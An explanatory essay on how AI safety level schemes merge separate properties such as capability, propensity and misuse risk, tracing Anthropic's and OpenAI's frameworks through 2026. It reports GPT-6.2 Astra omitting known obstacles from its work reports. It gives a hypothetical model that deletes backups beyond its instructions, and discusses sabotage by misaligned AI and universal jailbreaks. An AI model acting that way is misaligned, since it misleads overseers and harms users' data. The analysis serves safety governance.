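# When a single safety level hides independent properties of AI systems

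## How several properties become one level

A level scheme sorts systems, functions or organisations into ordered categories. AI developers use level schemes to decide how heavily to guard a new model. Engineers have used them for much longer, for example to rate the safety controls on machines and the security of computers. One level usually stands for several properties at once, including what a system can do, what it tends to do and how easily a malicious user can use it to cause harm.

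Suppose two AI models are both rated level 3. The first can break into well-defended networks, and it keeps closely to what its user asked for. The second is a mediocre hacker, but it exceeds its instructions more often. For example, when told to tidy a folder, it sometimes deletes the backups too. The first model is more dangerous if a criminal uses it, while the second is more dangerous if left unsupervised with a company's files. Anyone who sees only "level 3" will apply the same safeguards to both.

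In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer points to an apparent contradiction in Anthropic's account of its Claude Mythos Preview. By every measure the company reported, this was its best-aligned model, the one that best did what people intended, yet it also posed the greatest alignment risk. The model rarely behaved badly, but when it did, it was reckless and very capable. Yalvaçer thinks Anthropic leaves the puzzle open. Separate ratings for propensity (what a model tends to do) and capability (what it is able to do) make the contradiction much less puzzling, because the propensity to behave badly fell while capability rose.

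OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities against thresholds called High and Critical. GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same rating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the successor's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests. GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than its predecessor at cybersecurity tasks, but it is also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. The Critical rating does not cover that kind of candour or obedience. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts its tests of whether the model obeys restrictions in a chapter on alignment, separate from the chapter on dangerous capabilities.

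### Dimensions, profiles and order

A dimension is a property that an assessor can rate separately, and a profile is the list of a system's ratings on all the dimensions. One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. For example, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol both reach Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, but only Astra reaches High for AI self-improvement. Astra therefore dominates Sol on these dimensions, and no sensible way of combining the ratings would put Sol above Astra. Two profiles are incomparable when each is higher than the other on some dimension, as with the skilled hacker and the careless assistant.

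The levels form an ordinal scale, which shows which of two things ranks higher but not by how much. The term comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which uses the hardness of minerals as its classic example. Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers leave the scale intact. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order, so levels 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be numbered 1, 10 and 11.

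Two dimensions are "orthogonal" in the loose sense if they can vary separately, and in the strict statistical sense if they are uncorrelated. Height and weight can vary separately, since there are thin tall people, but they are correlated. Two quantities can also be uncorrelated but unable to vary separately. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, x and its square have a correlation of zero, even though x determines its square.

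For the danger of AI models the loose sense usually matters most, and here there is direct evidence. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. As SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) recounts, an early version with the external biological filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one. Resistance to misuse went from almost nothing to complete on that test within about two weeks, while SecureBio found no distinct step change in biological capability from earlier models. (Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout.)

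### One set of ratings, several orders

An evaluator might rate each of three systems from 1 to 5 on dangerous capability, propensity to exceed instructions and ease of misuse, with higher numbers meaning more danger.

| System | Capability | Propensity | Ease of misuse | Highest | Lowest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

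No system dominates another, so to rank them an assessor needs an aggregation rule, which turns each profile into a single level. Ranking by each system's highest rating gives the order A, B, C. Ranking by the lowest gives C, B, A. The sum puts C first and ties A with B. If capability counts double in the sum, A ranks first with 13 points, and if propensity counts triple, B ranks first with 16. The same ratings can therefore make any of the three "the most dangerous system", depending on the rule.

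These rules make different assumptions about how harm happens. Taking the highest rating makes sense if one bad property is enough to cause a disaster. Taking the lowest makes sense if every property has to be bad at once. For example, a model with no dangerous ability can do little damage, however prone it is to disobey instructions. Adding the ratings assumes that a decrease in one property offsets an increase in another at a fixed rate.

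Working schemes often mix rules for combining ratings. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for rationing access to AI systems, a high autonomy rating pushes a system towards Tier 3 even when its capability alone would indicate Tier 2. The stated reason is that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any misuse or malfunction. Taken literally, this would mean multiplying the ratings, but ordinal ratings cannot be meaningfully multiplied, so an override is a reasonable substitute. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, averages the scores that apply and also keeps the highest single score. The average alone would be a poor guide because an agent with one 3 and eleven 1s has the same average, 1.17, as an agent with two 2s and ten 1s.

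### Unlike systems in one level, and orders that do not exist

The number of profiles that share a level shows how much information a rule discards. Three dimensions with five ratings each allow 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 profiles. The highest-rating rule puts every profile with at least one 5 in the top level. Since 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles have no 5, the top level holds the other 61, nearly half of the total, ranging from (5,1,1) to (5,5,5). Levels 4, 3, 2 and 1 hold 37, 19, 7 and 1 profiles, respectively.

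Combining several scores into one level treats unlike systems as alike, and extra dimensions make this error worse. If the twelve scores in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* were combined only by taking the highest rating, more than 99% of the 531,441 possible profiles would be rated High. Adding the scores spreads profiles more evenly. With three scores from 1 to 5, the 125 possible profiles have thirteen possible totals, and at most 19 profiles share a total. But (5,1,3) and (3,3,3) still get the same total. Risk matrices, the grids that combine likelihood with severity, lose information in the same way. All these figures count possible profiles, not actual systems, so the loss is smaller if real systems occupy only a few of the 125.

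Ranking incomparable systems is a different error, and adding more levels does not fix it. A scheme with a thousand levels would still have to rank A above B, below B or equal to B, even though their ratings support none of these rankings.

The chance that two systems can be ranked at all falls as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose systems X and Y are picked at random and the d dimensions are independent and continuous, so there are no ties. X is higher than Y on any one dimension with probability 1/2, and on all d of them with probability (1/2)^d. The same is true of Y. Both cannot happen at once, so the chance that one system dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^d, or 2^(1 − d). That is one half for two dimensions, one quarter for three and 1 in 256 for nine. With ratings from 1 to 5 instead, the chance for three dimensions rises to about 42%, because coarse ratings turn some disagreements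 into ties. Positive correlation between the dimensions also raises the chance.

*DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for testing the safety of language models, evaluated 14 models on nine dimensions of severe risk. No model came first on more than two dimensions, and eight different models led on at least one. Some pairs of models may still be rankable, but the overall ranking reported with these results depends on the rule used to combine the dimensions.

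### Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

One might hope that a cleverer rule would get round all this. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, for a large class of rules, it cannot. His theorem is about voters who rank candidates, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes how criteria can take the voters' place. Each criterion then supplies a ranking of the systems, and the rule turns these into one overall ranking. Arrow's conditions become:

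- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings (unrestricted domain).
- The result is always an order, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
- If every criterion puts X above Y, the overall ranking does too (weak Pareto).
- There is no single criterion whose strict preferences the overall ranking always follows (non-dictatorship).
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the criteria order those two, whatever happens to other systems (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

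With more than two systems, no rule meets all five.

Majority voting between criteria can produce cycles. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, compared some older language models on accuracy, speed and brevity. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three criteria, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Cycles like this appeared in 51 of 57 subjects. Averaging each model's ranks removes the cycles but violates independence. On world history questions, adding Llama-2 to the comparison reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5, though neither had changed.

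The theorem's importance is easy to overstate, because it concerns rules that must handle every combination of rankings, and criteria often agree. Gordienko and colleagues examined 198,702 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, and found that majority rule gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. It always gave a consistent ranking with three measures of accuracy, and did so 80.84% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. The philosopher Susan Hurley, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that the requirement to handle every combination, called unrestricted domain, doesn't even make sense for moral criteria, because a criterion, unlike a voter, can rank given options in only one way. Her objection has less force for a level scheme, because its designers have to fix the rule before they know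 which systems it will be applied to.

Arrow's theorem also does not require anyone to produce a complete order. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that benchmark designers usually aim for one despite the theorem, and instead uses rankings that leave some pairs unranked.

The most important way around Arrow's theorem is to use grades. Arrow's voters can only rank, whereas the assessors of A, B and C rated each system on a fixed scale. Taking the median of such grades satisfies all five conditions, restated for grades, when the number of criteria is odd and at least three. The highest-rating rule also satisfies them. So Arrow's theorem does not rule out levels in general, but a grade must mean the same thing for every criterion, so that a 4 for capability is as bad as a 4 for propensity. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a closely related impossibility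 result applies.

Suppose the assessors of A, B and C adopt a stricter capability scale, so that the old ratings 5, 3 and 2 become 3, 2 and 1. The three systems keep their order on capability, but under the highest-rating rule B now comes first with 4, and A and C tie at 3. Someone has to decide what level of hacking skill is as bad as a given rate of disobedience, because no measurement establishes it. Most of the argument about an aggregation rule should be about that decision.

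### Levels are not equal steps

Treating levels as equal steps is another error, and it can occur even when a scale measures only one property. People make it when they report that a fleet of systems averages level 2.4, or assume that going from level 3 to 4 adds as much danger as going from 2 to 3. Stevens warned that means on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.

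*Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* shows that rescoring ratings can change which group has the higher mean, even if the order of the ratings stays the same. In its example, one group scores 4, 4 and 4, and another scores 5, 4 and 1, so the means are 4 and 3.33. If 5 is rescored as 200, 4 as 100 and 1 as 3, the means become 100 and 101, and the second group is ahead. The ranking of A, B and C by their sums can change in the same way. If each step up the scale doubles the danger, so that ratings 1 to 5 stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then A totals 19, B and C tie at 12, and C is no longer first. The blog post *Ordinal data* (2025) gives a medical example in which a death ranks as worse than a heart attack, but the ranking doesn't show whether it is worse than two heart attacks, or ten, or fifty.

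Statisticians disagree about how strictly to limit the averaging of ordinal data. Stevens himself allowed it a "pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his typology at all to choose statistics, partly because its users ignore decades of work in data analysis. An average can be useful for exploring data, but a decision to release a model should not rest on one if an equally legitimate numbering would reverse the result.

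### The case for levels

A rating is often used to make a decision much simpler than the rating itself, such as whether to release a model or hold it back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) tabulates the schemes of several AI developers with the action for each tier. Under one scheme, the company deploys and monitors low-risk systems, restricts or withholds systems with an identified risk, and does not deploy high-risk systems. Staff can apply these rules at short notice, and outsiders can check whether they did.

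Levels also make agreement much easier. Suppose a committee must decide in advance which of the 125 profiles it would release, and its only rule is that if it releases one profile, it must also release every profile that is no more dangerous on any property. It has more than 267 million options. With five levels it has six, because it only has to choose where to draw the line.

Keeping a profile of separate ratings does not avoid aggregation. Anyone who uses the profile to decide whether to release a system still has to combine the ratings, perhaps by a rule that nobody wrote down. A published rule can at least be criticized. Combining the ratings also loses little information if the properties mostly rise together.

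The strength of this defence depends on whether every profile within a level requires the same action. The highest-rating rule puts (5,1,1), (1,5,1) and (1,1,5) in the top level. If the top level means "do not release", the differences between these profiles don't affect the decision. But if it means "add safeguards", the very capable model needs protection against theft, the disobedient one needs narrower permissions and closer monitoring, and the easily misused one needs better filters. An engineer who knows only that a model is at level 5 cannot tell which of these safeguards to add.

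## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to prepare for dangers that its models did not yet pose. The policy was based on if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. Anthropic called the steps in this system AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Over the next three years the company dismantled the system, and the main revisions separated properties that the levels had combined.

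### One level for a model and its protections

Anthropic modelled the ASLs loosely on biosafety levels, the four grades of containment that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, which included the Claude models of the time. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or if it showed low-level autonomous abilities. Either condition was enough, so this is a highest-rating rule. A model that could help build a weapon and a model that could copy itself to new servers would both be at ASL-3, and Anthropic would have to protect them in the same way. Anthropic left the definitions of ASL-4 and above for later.

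"ASL-3" could mean either a kind of model or the protections for it. Biologists classify microbes by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level, and the numbers need not match. HIV is in risk group 3, but laboratories routinely test patients' blood for it at biosafety level 2. Growing it in large quantities requires a higher level, because the danger also depends on what people do with the virus. The analogy between AI safety levels and biosafety levels is also weak because biosafety levels mainly guard against accidental infection and escape, while an AI developer also has to guard against thieves, malicious customers and the model's own behaviour.

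Version 1.0 was a poor measuring instrument, and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself. The company wanted its tests to give warning well before a model became dangerous, so it specified a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure of scale that combines computing power with better algorithms. Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. Some tests also omitted basic ways to improve a model's performance, such as asking it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that these tests had badly understated the models' abilities, and judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

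Version 1.0 also automatically required stricter safeguards for any model that could replicate and adapt autonomously. A year later, Anthropic no longer thought that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, needed ASL-3 safeguards.

As models approached the thresholds, a harder problem appeared, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Separating the dimensions does not resolve the ambiguity, because it arises within a single dimension.

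The levels were more useful for setting deadlines than for measuring AI systems. Anthropic says the ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy.

### Thresholds separate from safeguards

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic reserved the term ASL for safeguards, and capability thresholds determined when a model needed stronger ones. Anthropic made this change so that safeguards could follow specific abilities instead of broad categories of model, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It also demoted autonomous replication to a checkpoint, which leads to more testing and faster preparation but no automatic upgrade in safeguards, and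 added a threshold for systems that can significantly advance AI development.

The same revision changed how Anthropic decided whether a model had reached a threshold. Its staff had to make an affirmative case that the model was still far enough from the threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance. The policy therefore called for arguments well before the company gave up on higher safety levels.

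Version 2.1, from March 2025, split the AI research threshold in two and added another for weapons. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". That is a good reason to stop grouping them, but the promise had also set a deadline. Anthropic replaced it with a looser commitment to review all the thresholds whenever it raised its safeguards a level.

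As of May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the following requirements. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The deployment standard guards against misuse, and the security standard guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Threshold | Ability | Deployment standard | Security standard | Other requirement |
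|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | None |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected | Details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | None named | ASL-3 | A case that the company has dealt with the risks from misaligned goals |
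| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | None named | At least ASL-4 | A similar case expected |

The numbers no longer formed a single scale, since a research threshold numbered 4 required level 3 security. A model that could automate junior research but had little knowledge of weapons would need protection against theft and an argument about its goals, but no stronger filters for its users. Version 1.0 would have assigned that model a single level.

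Separate thresholds are an improvement only for the dangers they cover, and none covered cyberattacks. Anthropic promised to keep assessing models' ability to carry out such attacks, but left the threshold and safeguards for a later version of its policy.

### Whether attackers form one order

Security levels are based on the assumption that attackers can be ranked, so that a defence against strong ones also stops weak ones. In 2024, the research organisation RAND published the best-known scale of this kind for model weights, with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for increasingly capable attackers. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets, and SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop standard operations by the world's leading hacking institutions, and SL5 should stop those institutions' top-priority operations.

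Anthropic's ASL-3 standard must stop attackers including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but version 2.2 broadened the exclusion to "sophisticated" insiders and to insiders working for a foreign state.

Anthropic calls an insider sophisticated if that person has standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. The word describes access, not skill. A junior engineer with access may not know how to break into a network, while a criminal gang with no access may be expert at it. Neither attacker is stronger in both respects, and background checks on staff do nothing to stop the gang.

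ASL-3 covers state hackers who attack many targets with broad techniques but not those who single out Anthropic, so the same agency could be included or excluded depending on its motivation to get Claude. RAND's scale can still rank defences, because an SL4 system is meant to stop everything that an SL3 system stops. ASL-3 has no exact place on that scale, since it covers the criminal syndicates of SL3 but not all the insiders.

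Anthropic made the change because it thought the insiders mattered little to the threats in question. The danger at CBRN-3 is that many people gain access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft by employees, few of whom could steal the weights. At AI R&D-4, the concern was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally doesn't require stealing the weights.

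This is a sensible way to set a standard, but the argument about weapons is incomplete. An insider who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and Anthropic cannot recall published weights the way it can patch a jailbreak. The timing was also awkward, because the company narrowed the standard in the same month it put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. The name stayed the same, so anyone who knew only that "ASL-3" was in force could not tell that the standard now covered fewer insiders.

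### Four thresholds in place of higher levels

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and gave three reasons: the tests were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could easily meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. It quoted RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

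The new policy has four thresholds, each with two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to take the first set whatever its competitors do. It thinks the whole industry should take the second set, but does not promise to do so alone. The latest version is 3.4, from July 2026.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every leading developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: AI can significantly help people with basic technical training | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
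| Novel chemical or biological weapons: AI can stand in for scarce experts | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same holds for well-resourced groups, probably with security near SL4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: AI has enough access and ability to commit disastrous sabotage | Report on abilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk | AI systems will not commit such sabotage |
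| Automated research in key domains: AI can replace or dramatically speed up top research teams | Log and monitor critical AI development, research stronger security, and test alignment and safeguards | State-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for its current protections. For future capabilities, it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and now specifies what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover. In the last row of the table, the argument must cover the insiders whom Anthropic dropped from ASL-3, even the chief executive.

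The recommendations can be partly ranked by strictness. Protection against misuse is stricter for novel weapons than for familiar ones, and the measures for automated research are at least as strict as those in every other row. But the measures for novel weapons and misaligned AI can't be ranked against each other, because novel weapons require more protection against outsiders and misaligned AI requires more protection against the AI itself.

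The thresholds have also changed. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model met the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help attackers cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, from May 2026, the model must be able to replace rare experts, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The new threshold requires more ability but less severe damage, so neither version is stricter on both counts.

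The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now promises delay only in certain situations, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the world may become less safe. That argument does not depend on whether danger has one dimension or several. Version 2.2 had separate thresholds and still required Anthropic to pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security that the company had not yet achieved.

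### The ratings in 2026

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic gives each model separate ratings for different risks. CB-1 means a model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 means it can replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. For the risk of harm from a model's own misaligned behaviour, Anthropic uses ordinary words such as "low" and "very low".

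The ratings moved separately. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 had CB-1 abilities but fell short of CB-2, the same judgment it had made of Mythos 5 in June. It raised its assessment of alignment risk, however, from "very low" to "low". The cards don't make clear when the alignment rating changed. Anthropic had already called the risk "low" in the June card for Mythos 5, but in the July card for Claude Opus 5 it wrote that it had assessed Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, as "very low".

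Capability can also change a lot within one rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a biology exercise from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Graders estimated that the work teams did with the model would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what score would have been high enough. He calls the decisions about thresholds "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well.

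For alignment, Anthropic does publish the reasoning behind the word. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out a case with eight main claims. One claim, about capability, is that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Four concern propensity, including the risk that someone has deliberately engineered a misaligned model. Two concern safeguards, and the remaining one is that Anthropic has considered the right threats.

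These claims support one another, which a checklist could not show. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned everywhere and nobody knew. But it also thinks such severe misalignment is very unlikely, so the case can hold even if the safeguards are weak. This resembles the lowest-rating rule, since several things have to go wrong at once. The case still ends in an overall assessment, and readers who look only at the word "low" miss this structure, as they would with a level.

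### A threshold met without a model that meets it

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents from November 2026 in which Anthropic appeared to contradict itself. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market launch, it said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

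Zinner points out that both statements can be true. In version 3.0, the test was whether "a model" could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Version 3.4 has two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. According to Zinner, the card describes Mythos 5.2 as not close to this. The second is "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, which is not a property of any one model.

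For the second route, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which overall AI capabilities improve, compared both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. In the policy's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so doubling the rate means fitting two years of growth into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold is not met if AI merely makes up for a slowdown elsewhere and progress stays constant.

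The estimated acceleration was close to the threshold. In the August report, Anthropic had put it at less than a factor of two. Zinner recounts that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw a private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the policy's example, this would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

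Mowshowitz rejects the judgement in the Mythos 5.2 card, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. That range is far wider than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so a yes or no answer depends heavily on how the assessor treats uncertainty. Allowing expectations to count makes sense for a warning, because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already over. But it also makes the answer harder to check, since the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

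The episode shows that Anthropic's ratings describe properties of different things. The ability to help with weapons is a property of the underlying model. Ease of misuse is a property of the product. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity so that anyone can use it. Whether a model is above the threshold for misaligned AI depends on the setting, including how much people rely on it and what it has access to. The same model could be above the threshold when it helps to train its successor and below it when it edits a customer's spreadsheet. The speed of research is a property of the company. A single ASL for "the model" would not have clearly covered most of these properties.

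### Whether anyone can check an argument

The main objection to the new scheme is that outsiders can check a rule more easily than an argument. Version 1.0 required evaluations every three months, so when Anthropic finished one round three days late, it could identify the breach exactly. No one can measure the shortfall in an argument about misalignment that precisely. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as good risk assessment.

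Anthropic replies that independent bodies should judge the arguments, ideally with the power to decide which developers must make them and whether they are good enough. Until then, it plans to have outside experts review its risk reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report with almost nothing removed, then publish their disagreements and their opinion of what the company has withheld from the public.

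METR's work gives this reply some support. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, which readers could not have learned from that report alone. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up competitors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the support for them on trust.

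A fixed list of controls would be easier to verify, but verification would show only that the controls exist. The arguments address whether they are strong enough, and Anthropic had already made its ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive in 2024 for a similar reason. Compliance with the older scheme was easiest to check on matters such as dates, where a breach did the least harm.

Anthropic could make its scheme easier to check by clarifying what the November determination triggers. Version 3.4 requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic has now declared the threshold met without naming a model that crossed it. Read literally, the policy may therefore not yet require the review, even though Anthropic says the danger the review was meant to address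 has arrived. Anthropic has said that it is still evaluating the implications.

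## OpenAI's capability thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic began with one level for a whole model and split it into separate ones over three years. OpenAI rated several dangers separately from the start. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) explains that abilities in different fields may improve at different rates, so the rules should apply when any one danger grows, "rather than only when they all increase together". Separate ratings avoided some of the problems of a single level. But they mostly cover what a model can do, and by 2026 OpenAI's models also differed a great deal in what they tended to do.

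### Four categories, each scored twice

The 2023 framework had four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and model autonomy (including self-replication and AI research). Each had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. For persuasion, low meant a model's writing was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and critical meant it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

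OpenAI planned to score each model twice in every category. The pre-mitigation score was for a version without safeguards, given extra training for the relevant misuse if that made it more dangerous. The post-mitigation score came from running the same tests on a version with safeguards. If the pre-mitigation score was high in any category, OpenAI had to tighten its security against theft. The company would release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that score was high or below.

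The framework had no formula for an overall score. One category was enough to trigger each rule, so in practice the framework worked like the highest-rating rule, but staff could still see which category was responsible. In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, a high score for persuasion leads the company to protect the model against theft, for example by foreign disinformation groups.

The post-mitigation score was a weaker measure, because a model that refuses the test questions will score low even if a determined user could bypass the refusals. OpenAI later called this method "flawed" and switched to assessing each safeguard directly.

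### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed the low and medium levels because they had not affected decisions, and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

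| Category | High | Critical | Safeguards at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Security, protection against misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Security, protection against misuse, protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use |
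| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by making progress five times as fast for several months | Security |

In all three categories, the central rule at Critical was that OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. At High, each category required a different set of safeguards. That is sensible, but "a High model" is therefore not a useful description unless the category is named.

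OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked dangers. It now tracked a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change, but also noted that persuasive ability is not necessarily dangerous, since researchers at Cornell and MIT had found chatbots effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories. But the same could be said of hacking ability, which defenders need. OpenAI's better argument is that the harm from persuasion is slower and more diffuse than the harm the framework was designed for.

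Fortune also described objections to a clause that let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could do this only if it announced the change, judged that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and stayed more protective than the rival. Even so, the safeguards required by a High rating could weaken without the rating changing.

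In the framework's main table, only the cybersecurity row calls for safeguards against misalignment. This is odd for self-improvement, because a model that does much of a company's research has many opportunities to sabotage it. The framework also has a second list, of "Research Categories" that OpenAI was not yet ready to track in full. One of these is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. Misalignment could matter in every tracked category under OpenAI's suggested response, which was to require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model at High or Critical in any of them, but OpenAI listed this only as a potential response. The 2023 version was firmer about the top level. It required dependable evidence that a model rated critical in any category before mitigation would not start critical-risk tasks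 unless explicitly told to.

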